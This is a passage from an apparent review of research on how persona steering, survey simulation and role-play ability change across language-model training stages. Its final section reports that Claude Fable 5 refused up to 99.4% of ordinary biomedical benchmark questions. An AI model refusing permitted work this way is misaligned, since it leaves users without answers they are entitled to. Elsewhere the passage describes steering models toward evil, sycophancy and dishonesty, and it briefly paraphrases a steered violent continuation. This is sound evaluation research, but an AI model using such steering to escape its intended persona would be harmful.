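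This mismatch arises partly because the method discards failures before calculating the average, so a model that succeeds one time in ten can still supply good examples of the trait. The pass rate also depends heavily on format. For the evil trait in the final base model, 72% of the generated pairs passed when the prompt described Alex, compared with 28% when it asked for a story and 14% when it asked for dialogue. The three resulting vectors had fairly similar average effects of 12.8, 12.2 and 9.9 points. The pass rate is a closer measure of role-play ability than the average effect, because it shows how often the model turns a description into behaviour.

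Moskvoretskii and colleagues also used vectors from pretraining to steer the finished Instruct model, and found that even early ones still worked. The size of the effect varied greatly:

| Source of vector | Evil | Sycophantic | Impolite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 billion tokens | +0.09 | +4.71 | +0.79 |
| 415 billion tokens | +2.07 | +7.18 | +1.22 |
| 3.0 trillion tokens | +4.79 | +11.09 | +6.31 |
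| End of pretraining | +11.30 | +7.11 | +9.61 |

The earliest evil vector had a statistically significant effect, but at 0.09 points on a 100-point scale, it was too small to matter in practice. Impolite vectors had no significant effect until 3 trillion tokens, about halfway through pretraining. The claim that early directions survive post-training is therefore well supported for sycophancy, but the useful directions for evil and impoliteness came later.

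The vectors also changed during pretraining. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions. The evil continuations became more sadistic as training went on, so scores for "evil" at two checkpoints may measure rather different personas.

### Effects after SFT, DPO and RLVR

The researchers then extracted a new vector from each post-trained checkpoint and used it to steer that same checkpoint:

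| Trait | Final base model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | +16.47 | +32.32 | +17.18 | +19.36 |
| Sycophantic | +16.21 | +41.52 | +26.07 | +20.14 |
| Impolite | +38.09 | +2.52 | +17.77 | +20.60 |
| Humorous | +5.25 | +23.27 | +11.04 | +8.59 |

The effects for evil and sycophancy fell sharply at DPO, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that this is the stage that reduces harmful traits. They also warn that the effects may have risen at SFT only because vectors are easier to extract from a model that follows instructions. This weakens their conclusion about DPO, because the fall is measured from the high SFT figures. The evil effect after DPO was about the same as in the base model.

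Humour is a benign control, since there is no obvious reason for training against harm to suppress jokes. Yet its effect fell by 53% at DPO, more than that of evil (47%) or sycophancy (37%). The effect of impoliteness rose, although training against harm might well discourage it. Something more general than harm reduction seems to have changed at DPO, such as how strongly the model responds to steering of any kind.

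A fairer comparison keeps the vector the same. When the researchers steered all three post-trained checkpoints with the vectors from the final base model, the effects were as follows:

| Trait | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | +24.04 | +12.62 | +11.30 |
| Sycophantic | +9.79 | +7.70 | +7.11 |
| Impolite | +20.01 | +10.30 | +9.61 |
| Humorous | +6.41 | +3.17 | +1.15 |

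The same sycophantic vector added 16.21 points in the base model, so the effect now falls at SFT instead of rising sharply. This supports the warning about easier extraction. For impoliteness, the SFT model's own vector added only 2.52 points, but the base model's vector added 20.01. The SFT model could evidently still produce rude text, so its low result in the first table was mostly due to a poor vector, though the two tests also used different layers and strengths.

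The fall at DPO is robust for evil, since all 15 evil vectors tested, taken from different points in pretraining, had less effect after DPO than after SFT. For sycophancy, 13 of the 15 vectors had slightly more effect after DPO. The final base vector is one of the two exceptions, so the apparent fall in sycophancy depends a good deal on which vector we choose.

Differences between neighbouring checkpoints can also be as large as those between training stages. Near the end of pretraining, between 6.03 and 6.08 trillion tokens, the sycophantic effect fell from 36.15 to 16.21. That drop is larger than the 15.45-point drop at DPO, and it happened before the model had received any preference training. The stage figures come from one training run, so we can't tell how much they would vary if the developers trained the model again.

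The final base model is also an imperfect baseline because its training already included instruction examples and written-out reasoning. The developers added these in the later part of base training because they improved every base-model score measured, according to their report, *Olmo 3* (2025). The base and post-trained versions also received prompts in different formats, so comparisons among the three post-trained checkpoints are more reliable than comparisons with the base model.

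### The replication on Apertus-8B

Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated much of the study on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data. Its first available checkpoint is at 210 billion tokens, 1.4% of the way through pretraining. At that point, the evil and impolite vectors already had significant effects, and the sycophantic vector's effect of 8.53 points narrowly missed significance. These results are consistent with the vectors forming early, but they can't confirm the 0.22% figure because no earlier checkpoint is available.

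The pass rate and steering again gave different results for humour. Apertus's pass rate was low until the last checkpoints, but the vectors steered Apertus towards humour better than they steered OLMo-3.

The final base vectors for sycophancy and impoliteness still worked well on the post-trained Apertus model, adding 29.78 and 28.65 points. The evil vector added only 4.52, compared with 13.96 in the base model, even with a stronger push. Most of the earlier evil vectors did no better. This looks more like a change in one trait than a general loss of steerability, so it is better evidence than the OLMo-3 results that post-training can affect evil in particular. The experiment used only the finished Instruct model, so it doesn't test whether the change happens at DPO.

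### From steering to role-play

A working persona vector shows that a model can produce text a judge recognises as evil, but playing an evil character takes considerably more. After 21 billion tokens of training, a steered OLMo-3 continued the opening "If Alex had to deal with competitors in business" by writing that the only way to get rid of them was to kill them, and then described Alex killing and maiming people. The judge gave this 89.5 for evil. The test doesn't measure whether a model can give a character a plausible motive or a distinctive voice, or keep the character consistent over a scene, and the continuations stop after 64 tokens. A model could therefore score well and still be unable to write a schemer like Maeve.

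These tests also omit the description of Alex's character and rely on the vector to elicit evil behavior, so they provide little evidence about whether the model would succeed if given such a description.

A weak steering effect is equally hard to interpret, partly because the trait may already be strong without steering. Zeng and colleagues tested nine traits useful for completing tasks, such as being collaborative and goal-oriented. Both of their models showed these traits strongly without steering, and steering added only 2 to 4 points on average. That small gain is not evidence that the models were reluctant to collaborate. The stage tables for OLMo-3 give only the difference between the steered and unsteered scores, so high unsteered scores could explain some of the small effects, most plausibly for sycophancy.

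Another possible cause is a poorly chosen vector. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, froze 18 models and trained only one vector per layer, which was added regardless of the input. Average accuracy on 17 tasks rose from 62.0% to 74.6%, matching a common fine-tuning method that changes far more parameters. A fixed vector can therefore improve performance a lot when training finds the right one, and a simple difference of averages may miss it. But success with a trained vector doesn't prove that the model already had the skill, because the same technique also taught models an arbitrary letter cipher that they could not have known.

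The strongest reason not to treat Δ as a measure of willingness comes from a test of the same OLMo-3 checkpoints on harmful requests. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) used two collections of these requests and had a judge model mark the unsafe answers. On SORRY-Bench, the unsafe rate was 39.0% for the base model, 3.0% after SFT on the Instruct branch and 3.9% for the finished model. On AILuminate, the rates were 35.4%, 4.8% and 9.8%. DPO raised the unsafe rate slightly.

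The SFT checkpoint was therefore the least willing to help with harmful requests and the easiest to steer towards evil. Helping with a harmful request is a different behaviour from playing an evil character, but the result shows that a larger steering effect does not necessarily mean a more willing model. Most of the reduction in harmful answers had also happened before DPO. Jun and colleagues found that a larger OLMo model became less faithful to immoral characters at DPO, which fits the fall in the evil steering effect better than it fits the unsafe rate. Models may well learn to soften villains and to refuse dangerous requests at different stages of training.

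The effects of pretraining can also stay hidden until later. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) compared ordinary pretraining with a recipe meant to build in a desired persona from the start. At the end of pretraining, the two models scored 49.3% and 52.1% on a test of the intended values, and the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the gap appeared only after post-training designed to bring out the persona. A tester who compared only the base checkpoints would have concluded that the recipe had almost no effect.

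### Steering honesty on two branches

In *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) also measured how steerable OLMo-3 is at each training stage, using honesty as the trait and a trained adjustment instead of a difference of averages. The adjustment changes some of the model's weights. One setting is meant to make the model more honest, and the opposite setting less honest. Clark trained it on 800 pairs of prompts that differed only in the words "honest" and "dishonest", then tested the model on 1,360 yes-or-no moral dilemmas, such as whether to tell a white lie about being late for work, plus control questions on topics such as arithmetic and favourite colours.

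The score rewards answers that change in the intended direction and subtracts those that change the wrong way:

net = max(0, correct − wrong).

With 12 correct changes and 4 wrong ones, the net figure is 8. With 4 correct and 12 wrong, it is 0. Changes on the control questions lower the score further. On a scale from 0 to 100, the base model scored 0.0 and the post-trained checkpoints scored as follows:

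| Branch | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Think | 4.2 | 1.2 | 6.4 |

Steerability fell throughout the Instruct branch, but on the Think branch it fell at DPO and then recovered. Clark hypothesizes that safety training on the Instruct branch may install filters that detect and block attempts to change the model's persona, while reasoning training on the Think branch may keep the internal structure more flexible. Clark didn't look for such filters directly.

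The differences in the table could be due to chance, since they span about 6 points and Clark reports that results typically vary by 5 to 7 points when the same training starts from different random settings. The final Think model scored high, but steering changed 22.5% of its answers to the control questions, compared with 14.5% of its answers on honesty. Much of the recovery in its score may therefore reflect a general tendency to change answers when steered.

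The history of the branches is another problem for the hypothesis. Clark describes them as separating after SFT, but the Instruct branch builds on the Think branch's SFT checkpoint, so the difference between 4.2 and 1.8 may itself be an effect of further training. Clark also says the Instruct branch received reinforcement learning for refusals and the Think branch for correct answers, but *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* describes the same reinforcement learning stage for both. If that is right, the final stage lowered one score and raised the other because of what the two models had learned before it, or because one of them writes out its reasoning.

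Clark's score of zero for the base model also seems odd given that Moskvoretskii and colleagues raised the same model's evil score by 16 points. The two studies differ in their traits, methods and tasks. Clark suggests that the base model failed because it doesn't follow instructions, and answering a yes-or-no question about a dilemma does require more of it than finishing a sentence about Alex.

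Clark also tried telling the models to pretend to be honest or dishonest, which is closer to ordinary role-play. On the Instruct branch, this scored 10.8 after SFT and 0.0 after both DPO and the final stage. The instruction still affected the models that scored 0.0. After DPO, it changed 3.3% of the honesty answers, while the rate of changes in the wrong direction was 7.4%. When told to pretend to be dishonest, the finished Think model sometimes began its reasoning with "As a dishonest person, I might" but then discussed the lie with detachment, keeping much of the assistant's manner.

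## Survey answers before and after post-training

Clark's yes-or-no dilemmas have an advantage over free writing because a model can answer them in one word. A base model that becomes incoherent after a paragraph can still choose between A and B, and a post-trained model has less opportunity to decline. Two large studies use closed questions like these to compare base models with their post-trained versions. The personas are ordinary people, such as a survey respondent in Kenya or someone who avoids risk, so the researchers can check many of the answers against those of real people.

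### Predicting a crowd's answers

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 existing datasets into one test of how well models simulate groups of people. The datasets include opinion surveys from Africa, Europe and Latin America, moral dilemmas, personality tests, gambles and ratings of jokes. The model gets a prompt saying that it is a group of people with something in common, such as American crowd workers, followed by a multiple-choice question, and has to predict what share of the group chose each answer. The test has 7,167 cases about broad populations and 6,343 about narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49.

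The error is half the sum of the differences between the real and predicted shares, known as the total variation distance:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

where P is the human distribution of answers and Q is the model's. The score compares this error with that of U, a guess that gives every answer an equal share:

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U)).

Suppose 80% of people would divert a runaway train and the model predicts 70%. The model's error is 0.10, the error of an equal guess (50%) is 0.30, and the score is about 67. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a prediction worse than the equal guess scores below 0. The formula is undefined when people split evenly, because the denominator, the equal guess's error, is zero, so the researchers replace the denominator with its average over the whole dataset.

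The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, and ten models scored below 0. Thirteen pairs of base and post-trained models allow a comparison before and after post-training.

### Where people agree and where they differ

Hu and colleagues sorted the questions by how much people disagreed, using normalised entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log K,

where K is the number of possible answers. H is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when the answers are evenly spread. Post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew, vanished at an entropy of about 0.8, and became a loss beyond that. For a question with two answers, an entropy of 0.8 means a split of about 76 to 24.

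The correlation between human entropy and the benefit of post-training was −0.942. This appears to be calculated from averages over groups of questions with similar entropy, which hides most of the variation between individual questions. In a regression on individual questions, the dataset, the model and human entropy together explained only about 17% of the variation in error.

The researchers conclude that base models preserve the diversity of human opinion and that post-training narrows it. But a base model that knew nothing about people could produce the same pattern. Imagine one model that always predicts 50/50 and another that always predicts 90/10 in favour of the more popular answer:

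| Real split | Error of the 50/50 model | Error of the 90/10 model |
|---|---|---|
| 95 to 5 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 55 to 45 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The 50/50 model does better on the divided question only because its constant answer happens to be nearly right there. The same may well be true of some base models. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.21 overall, hardly better than equal shares, but the best base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.90, so it must have had some information about the groups.

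Hu and colleagues explain the narrowing by the goals of training. Pretraining penalises a model heavily for giving almost no probability to something that people do write, so the model learns to cover everything. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for concentrating on answers that score well, and the penalty for ignoring other reasonable answers is small. This is plausible, but it can't explain changes at SFT, which trains the model to imitate text in much the same way as pretraining does. The OLMo 2 checkpoints show large drops at that stage:

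| Model size | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 2.56 | −11.36 | −19.62 | −21.36 |
| 13 billion parameters | 13.83 | −20.54 | 9.42 | 9.59 |
| 32 billion parameters | 15.90 | 11.28 | 19.80 | 18.32 |

The score fell at SFT in all three model sizes, then rose at DPO in the two larger ones. If preference training caused most of the decline, we would expect the score in those two to fall at DPO. However, the researchers also changed how they questioned the models between the first two columns.

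### Two ways of asking

For base models, Hu and colleagues recorded the probability of each answer letter as the next word. They asked post-trained models to write out a percentage for each answer, because letter probabilities gave much lower scores in every post-trained model they tested, often far below zero. Using the method that suits each kind of model is reasonable for a leaderboard.

The apparent effect of post-training depends on how the answers are measured. With written percentages, post-training seems to help on average, but with letter probabilities for both versions, it would seem to do a great deal of harm. The researchers did not report how well base models write percentages, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the method.

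The two methods also measure different things. A letter probability shows which answer the model would pick as a member of the group, while a percentage is an estimate made from outside it. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) calls these emulation and estimation, and other studies have found large gaps between their results. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B chose destinations for people flying from Indianapolis. It named only two destinations when asked 300 times for a single choice, but about 35 when asked once for a full distribution.

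Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that this gap widens with each stage of post-training. Asking a model to describe the distribution of answers produced less than half the error of collecting answers from individual personas. A post-trained model may therefore be able to describe how opinions vary across a group but still give the same answer whichever member it plays. Individual answers are the more relevant measure of role-play, but SimBench doesn't use them for post-trained models.

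Centaur and Minitaur, two Llama models fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments, allow a cleaner comparison because Hu and colleagues class them with the base models, so the method of questioning apparently stayed the same. Centaur's score rose from 1.21 to 8.54 with fine-tuning, and Minitaur's rose from 4.12 to 14.50. Centaur has 70 billion parameters and Minitaur has 8 billion. Like the base models, both did better where people disagreed. Further training therefore doesn't have to narrow a model's answers, at least when the training data consist of varied human choices.

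The choice of method can change how models rank. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models were more accurate when they stated a distribution than when the researchers built one from repeated answers. Centaur ranked second on repeated answers and last on stated distributions. A tester who compares checkpoints should use both methods on both versions, even if one method suits one version badly.

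### Splitting the effect of post-training

Hu and colleagues also tried to separate the good and bad effects of post-training with a mediation analysis. This method divides the effect of a cause into a part that works through a chosen intermediate step and a part that doesn't. Here the cause X is post-training (1 for a post-trained model, 0 for a base model), the intermediate step M is the entropy of the model's predicted answers, and the outcome Y is the SimBench score. The analysis fits two equations:

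M = aX + controls

Y = c′X + bM + controls.

The controls are the entropy of the human answers, the dataset and the model family. The estimate of a is −0.11, meaning post-training narrowed the predictions. The estimate of b is 15.60, so wider predictions went with higher scores. Multiplying the unrounded estimates gives an indirect effect of −1.74. Adding the direct effect, c′, of +6.46 gives a total benefit of 4.72 points.

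The researchers think the direct effect probably comes from better instruction following and a better grasp of the persona, but they measured neither. The figure of 6.46 includes every effect of post-training that doesn't pass through the entropy of the predictions, plus the effect of switching from letter probabilities to written percentages. That switch happened in exactly the post-trained models, so no regression on these data can separate the two. The entropy figures have the same weakness, because M was also obtained by different methods in the two groups.

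A mediation analysis also assumes that no unmeasured factor influences both the intermediate step and the outcome. General knowledge could easily influence both. A model that knows a group well may make confident predictions where the group agrees and spread its predictions across several answers where the group is divided, and it will also score higher. The analysis controls for model family but not model size.

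The second equation also assumes that wider predictions help equally on every question, because it gives b a single value. This conflicts with the study's main result, since wider predictions should help where people differ and hurt where they agree. The indirect effect of −1.74 is therefore an average over this mix of questions, and a test with more questions on which people differ would probably give a larger loss.

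The −1.74 may reflect overconfidence rather than a loss of willingness, because a narrow prediction isn't a refusal. The direct effect of +6.46 may combine a gain in role-play ability with some loss of willingness, if reluctance to express certain opinions lowered the score by less than better instruction following raised it.

### Machiavellian answers

Some of the lowest scores might seem to show such reluctance. One dataset comes from a test of Machiavellianism, the view that manipulation is justified when it works. The test asks people how far they agree with 20 statements, including one that says we should hide our real reasons unless revealing them is useful. Even the best models did extremely badly on this dataset, often worse than the equal guess. They also did badly on belief in conspiracy theories and on how funny people find jokes. Hu and colleagues suggest that safety training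 stops models from simulating views that it discourages, and they cite the study of villains by Yi and colleagues.

There is little evidence for this. The breakdown by dataset covers only the five best models, all of them post-trained, so it can't show whether their base versions did better. Models also failed at rating jokes, which is mostly harmless. GPT-4.1 scored 61.9 on a test of right-wing authoritarianism, which should conflict with safety training at least as much as conspiracy theories do.

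The persona in the prompt was also a user of a personality-test website rather than a schemer, and the real answers came from 73,489 volunteers who had taken the test there. A model could fail by overestimating how nice these people were, which would be a lack of knowledge. Playing a fictional villain tests something else, because the model has a description of the character's malice and has to act on it.

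The scoring can also exaggerate failures on some datasets. An error of 0.20 scores 43 on a dataset where the equal guess has an average error of 0.35, but −33 on one where its average error is 0.15. The same error therefore scores lower on datasets where people's answers are widely spread.

### Survey simulation and general ability

For eight of the models, Hu and colleagues compared SimBench scores with results on five other tests:

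| Test | What it measures | Correlation with SimBench |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science questions | 0.86 |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | People's preferences between chatbots | 0.71 |
| OTIS AIME | Competition mathematics | 0.48 |

The researchers conclude that simulating people depends most on broad knowledge. With only eight models, the order of the five tests by their correlation with SimBench is uncertain. The rough 95% intervals for MMLU-Pro (about 0.69 to 0.99) and the mathematics test (−0.34 to 0.89) overlap. The correlation with MMLU-Pro is still strong enough that a later checkpoint might score higher on SimBench only because it has broader knowledge, which is a reason to adjust for general capability.

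Playing characters from novels may depend less on this kind of general ability. In the study by Yi and colleagues, Arena scores poorly predicted how well chatbots role-played, although the chatbots were all of similar strength. This is a reason not to use a survey test in place of a role-play test.

### Persona effects as log-odds

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, avoided the change of method by giving both versions of each model the same prompt. The prompt contains four examples with balanced answers, followed by a one-sentence persona, a situation, and two options, A and B. They tested 57 attributes, from age and occupation to risk tolerance and hobbies, on seven pairs of base and post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

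A persona effect is the change in the model's answer when one attribute changes and everything else stays the same. For a question q and a persona P, the log-odds of answering A are

z(q, P) = ln p(A) − ln p(B),

and the effect of changing persona P₁ to P₂ is

d = z(q, P₂) − z(q, P₁).

In an invented example, a model chooses between joining a neighbourhood clean-up (A) and visiting an exhibition (B). When the base model plays a solitary person, it gives A a probability of 50%, so the log-odds of A are 0. When it plays a sociable person, it gives A 80%, so the log-odds are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The persona effect is the difference between the two, 1.39. After training, the probabilities are 50% for the solitary person and 94% for the sociable one, and the effect is about 2.8, twice as large.

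The subtraction removes any preference the model has regardless of persona. If post-training makes a model more public-spirited in every role, the log-odds of choosing the clean-up rise for both personas and the difference stays the same. A fixed preference for the letter A also cancels out. Reversing the order of the options changed the effects somewhat, but the effects from the two orders still correlated at 0.71 to 0.94.

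Most of the models reacted more strongly to a persona after post-training. Across the seven pairs, the average size of the effects after training was 0.76 to 4.96 times the size in the base model. In OLMo-3, SFT amplified the effects for 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but the effects of gender shrank in all three question types.

The smaller gender effects could come from training against stereotypes or from the model learning that gender barely predicts answers to these questions. In the first case the model might be suppressing differences it could still produce, while in the second it would have become more accurate. Comparing its answers with those of real men and women would help separate these explanations, but the researchers wrote the questions for the study and had no human answers to them.

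### One multiplier or many

Zhou and colleagues then asked whether training simply turns all persona effects up or down together. If x is an effect before a training stage and y the same effect afterwards, the simplest rule is

y = gx,

with the same multiplier g for every attribute. The researchers compared the error of this rule on new questions with the error of assuming no change at all. A low percentage means that one multiplier accounts for most of what the stage did:

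| Model | Error left after SFT | Error left after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | 63% | 31% |
| OLMo-3 | 97% | 27% |
| Tülu 3 | 64% | 22% |

DPO came much closer than SFT to scaling all the effects by a single multiplier. This difference was largest in OLMo-3, where the two stages changed the effects by similar amounts. That is evidence against the explanation that DPO only made smaller changes, which are easier to approximate with one multiplier. DPO made the effects in OLMo-3 1.80 times as large overall, and the final stage left them almost unchanged.

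Persona effects grew at DPO, whereas Jun and colleagues found that a larger OLMo model's fidelity to immoral characters nearly halved at that stage. If DPO made models less responsive to descriptions of people in general, we would expect persona effects to shrink too. The results fit the idea that DPO weakened something particular to immoral characters, but the comparison is only suggestive because the model sizes and tasks differ.

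The SFT result is harder to explain. The OLMo-3 SFT checkpoint comes from the Instruct branch, so the step from the base model also includes reasoning training. Giving each combination of attribute and question type its own multiplier reduced the typical prediction error in OLMo-3 only from 1.054 to 1.010 log-odds. The improvement was statistically significant, as it was in Qwen2.5, but most of the error remained, so much of the change at SFT must vary from question to question. A tester who used only a few questions could misjudge it.

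The prompt's wording also matters. The researchers tested six pairs with reworded prompts. In all six, multipliers learned from the old wording and rescaled to fit the new one predicted the effects less well than multipliers fitted directly to the new wording. A difference between two checkpoints is therefore more trustworthy if it holds for several wordings.

### Correcting overconfidence

A model whose answers change more when it is given a persona is role-playing better only if real people's answers differ in the same way. To test this, Zhou and colleagues took questions from OpinionQA, a collection of American survey results, and asked models to answer as people of different ages and sexes. They compared eight model families and scored each checkpoint by cross-entropy, which is measured in nats and heavily penalises confident wrong predictions.

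In every family, the checkpoint that reacted more strongly to personas was a post-trained one. In six of the eight families, that checkpoint predicted real answers worse than the base model did. The largest difference was 1.26 nats, for Qwen2.5, which is very large given that a model that always predicts 50/50 has a loss of 0.69 nats.

Much of it came from overconfidence. A standard correction is to divide the log-odds by a number called the temperature, T:

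p = σ(z / T),

where σ is the logistic function. Suppose people split 60 to 40 and the model gives the more popular answer 95%. Its log-odds are 2.94 and its loss is 1.23 nats. Dividing by a temperature of 7.3 brings the log-odds down to 0.40 and the prediction to 60%, and the loss falls to 0.67, the lowest possible for that question.

Zhou and colleagues fitted one temperature per checkpoint, using human answers to other questions. The added prediction error from choosing the more responsive checkpoint then fell to at most 0.005 nats in all eight families. After this adjustment for how confident their predictions were, the post-trained models were not much worse at predicting how people answer. A similar correction might remove some of the harm that SimBench found on questions where people disagree, but nobody has tested this on the percentages that models write out in SimBench.

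The correction also needs little data, since a temperature fitted on answers to 32 questions came within 0.002 nats of one fitted on all 84. But each checkpoint needs its own temperature, because reusing the base model's value after training added about 0.04 nats in Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1.

### Getting the direction right

Adjusting the temperature can't correct a model that gets the direction of a difference between two groups wrong. If the model wrongly predicts that regular churchgoers are more likely than other people to agree with a statement, it will still predict this after the adjustment, but with a smaller gap between the groups. The researchers therefore also tested whether models got the direction of group differences right.

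The study grouped survey respondents by religious attendance, marital status, city residence and volunteering, and split the respondents into two halves. One half showed 141 clear differences between groups. In the other half, 95% of these differences had the same direction, which sets a realistic upper limit for the models. Guessing would get the direction right half the time.

| Model | Base | Post-trained | Corrected interval for the change |
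|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 53.5% | 69.5% | 3.9 to 30.1 points |
| Tülu 3 | 53.5% | 61.0% | −1.1 to 17.1 points |
| Mistral | 62.8% | 67.4% | −4.6 to 14.4 points |
| Qwen2.5 | 63.8% | 67.4% | −3.9 to 11.3 points |
| Qwen3 | 69.9% | 69.5% | −10.0 to 9.5 points |
| Qwen3.5 | 62.8% | 61.0% | −10.8 to 7.0 points |
| OLMo-3 | 60.3% | 56.7% | −12.8 to 5.1 points |

Post-training made a statistically significant difference only in Llama-3.1, where it helped. The intervals for the other models are wide, so moderate changes in either direction remain possible. Tülu 3 starts from the same base model as Llama-3.1 but showed no significant change, which suggests the details of post-training may matter. However, the difference between the two post-trained models was not significant either.

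The base models were already far below the human limit, so post-training can't be the main reason for the poor results. Post-training didn't fix them either, since the post-trained models closed only 12% to 29% of the gap between a 50/50 guess and a perfect prediction on these four kinds of group, even with the temperature correction.

A larger persona effect is not in itself evidence of greater role-play ability, because a model can also produce a large effect by exaggerating the difference between two kinds of people or getting it backwards. OLMo-3's persona effects grew a great deal during post-training, but the finished model did not match the direction of the differences between human groups significantly more often than chance.

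### What a forced choice hides

Closed questions remove most of the trouble with fluency. A model can still refuse to answer them, but its refusals are less visible because the log-odds depend only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B. A model that gives A 75% and B 25% has log-odds of 1.10. So does a model that gives A 0.15% and B 0.05%, even though it would almost always write something other than A or B.

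Zhou and colleagues found this in the post-trained Qwen2.5 model, where A and B together sometimes had a probability of only 0.2%. The remaining probability might belong to a refusal, or to a harmless opening such as "The answer is". A tester could record the combined probability of the allowed answers for each persona and read a sample of what the model writes freely. If the combined probability fell only for objectionable personas, that would suggest unwillingness that the log-odds don't show. SimBench also counted no refusals from post-trained models, because the researchers asked again, up to five times, whenever an answer had the wrong format.

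Written answers can also give different results. When Zhou and colleagues had the models write short answers, the penalty for choosing the more responsive Qwen2.5 checkpoint was 0.594 nats, less than half the figure from letter probabilities. The researchers couldn't reliably classify the written answers from the post-trained OLMo-3 checkpoints, so there is no such check for the model with the clearest results on training stages.

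A multiple-choice answer also shows little about what a model does in a longer task. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), researchers gave models personas with traits such as agreeableness. The models' answers to personality questionnaires reliably revealed which persona they had, but their behaviour in other tasks mostly did not. SimBench found a similar but milder gap, with models better at predicting stated opinions than choices in gambles and moral dilemmas.

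Models' descriptions of their own default behaviour are not much more reliable. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared questionnaire answers with 2,500 samples of free writing rated by 151 people, and found an average correlation of only 0.09. In *AgentHabit* (2026), 14 models chose the option that best described how they usually behave during everyday tasks. Their choice matched their most common behaviour 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random answers. Neither study assigned characters, so they don't directly measure role-play, but both give reason to doubt that a model's survey answers predict how it would play a character.

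The short personas in these tests are also easier to respond to than a full character description. When Zhou and colleagues inserted single traits into long profiles of invented people, a trait had only 2% to 10% of the effect in the base models that it had on its own. Part of this drop may be appropriate, since one trait should matter less when the model knows much more about a person. But role-play prompts usually look more like the long profiles, so a trait that strongly affects survey answers on its own may have almost no effect as one line in a character sheet.

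## Scoring refusals and adjusting for general capability

SimBench avoided scoring refusals by asking the model again, but most role-play tests need a rule for scoring them. The choice of rule can determine which of two checkpoints scores higher.

### Zero, excluded or separate

Scoring refusals as zero gives the overall success rate described earlier, while excluding them gives only the share of attempts that are convincing. The tester can also report refusals and convincing attempts separately. In this invented example with 100 villain prompts, the first two rules put the checkpoints in opposite orders:

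| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 0 | 40 |
| Convincing answers | 60 | 48 |
| Score with refusals as zero | 60% | 48% |
| Score with refusals excluded | 60% | 80% |

The 48% is the success rate a user would get from the later checkpoint, while the 80% covers only the villains it agrees to play. If it had attempted the other 40 prompts, its success rate on the full set would lie between 48%, if it failed them all, and 88%, if it succeeded on them all. The earlier checkpoint's 60% falls inside that range, so these figures don't show which checkpoint plays villains better. A fairer comparison would score both checkpoints on the 60 prompts that the later one accepted, although the result would apply only to those prompts.

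Scoring refusals as zero also mixes them with other failures. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, counts refusals, unreadable answers and missing outputs as incorrect, so that every model's score has the same denominator. This is reasonable for an exam, but in a comparison of checkpoints it would put a base model's garbled text and a post-trained model's refusals in the same category. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) records refusals separately from unreadable output because the two are different facts about a model.

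Judge models also need an explicit rule for scoring refusals. In *Beyond Recall* (2026), a study of personalised answers, a refusal should have scored 1, but the judges gave refusals 1.27 on average. Some refusals scored 2 or 3, especially when the model recited related facts while declining. Similarly, a judge might give marks for fidelity to a model that declined to play Iago but described his scheming in detail.

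### When refusals look like ignorance

A rise in refusals can make a new model seem to know less than its predecessors. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 on eight biomedical benchmarks with fixed answer keys. The other three models rarely refused. Fable 5 refused between 8.0% and 99.4% of the questions on six benchmarks, although the paper's discussion counts only five. These are its results on three of them:

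| Benchmark | Refused | Refusals as zero | Refusals excluded | Best of the other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical licensing questions) | 17.4% | 79.7% | 96.6% | 96.0% |
| PubMedQA (questions on research abstracts) | 20.0% | 65.0% | 81.3% | 76.6% |
| MedXpertQA (specialist exams, text only) | 12.4% | 57.7% | 66.1% | 54.6% |

On MedQA, the two earlier Claude models scored 94.3% and 95.0%. Most of the gap between those scores and Fable 5's 79.7% came from refusals, but someone who saw only the 79.7% would conclude that the newer model had lost medical knowledge. The paper's totals imply that all three other models correctly answered at least 179 of the 222 questions that Fable 5 refused. Those questions were evidently not very hard, and Fable 5 would probably have answered most of them correctly too. A tester could do the same for role-play by checking how well an earlier checkpoint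 handles the prompts that a later one refuses.

Okonkwo and colleagues also conclude that Fable 5 matches or beats the other models on every benchmark when it answers. This is less certain, because they compared its accuracy on the questions it answered with the other models' accuracy on all the questions. On the 1,051 MedQA questions that Fable 5 answered, GPT-5's accuracy could have been anywhere from about 95% to 99%, so Fable 5's 96.6% may be better or worse. The MedQA questions that Fable 5 refused also differed in content from those it answered, since preclinical science made up 92.3% of the refused questions but only 45.1% of the answered ones.

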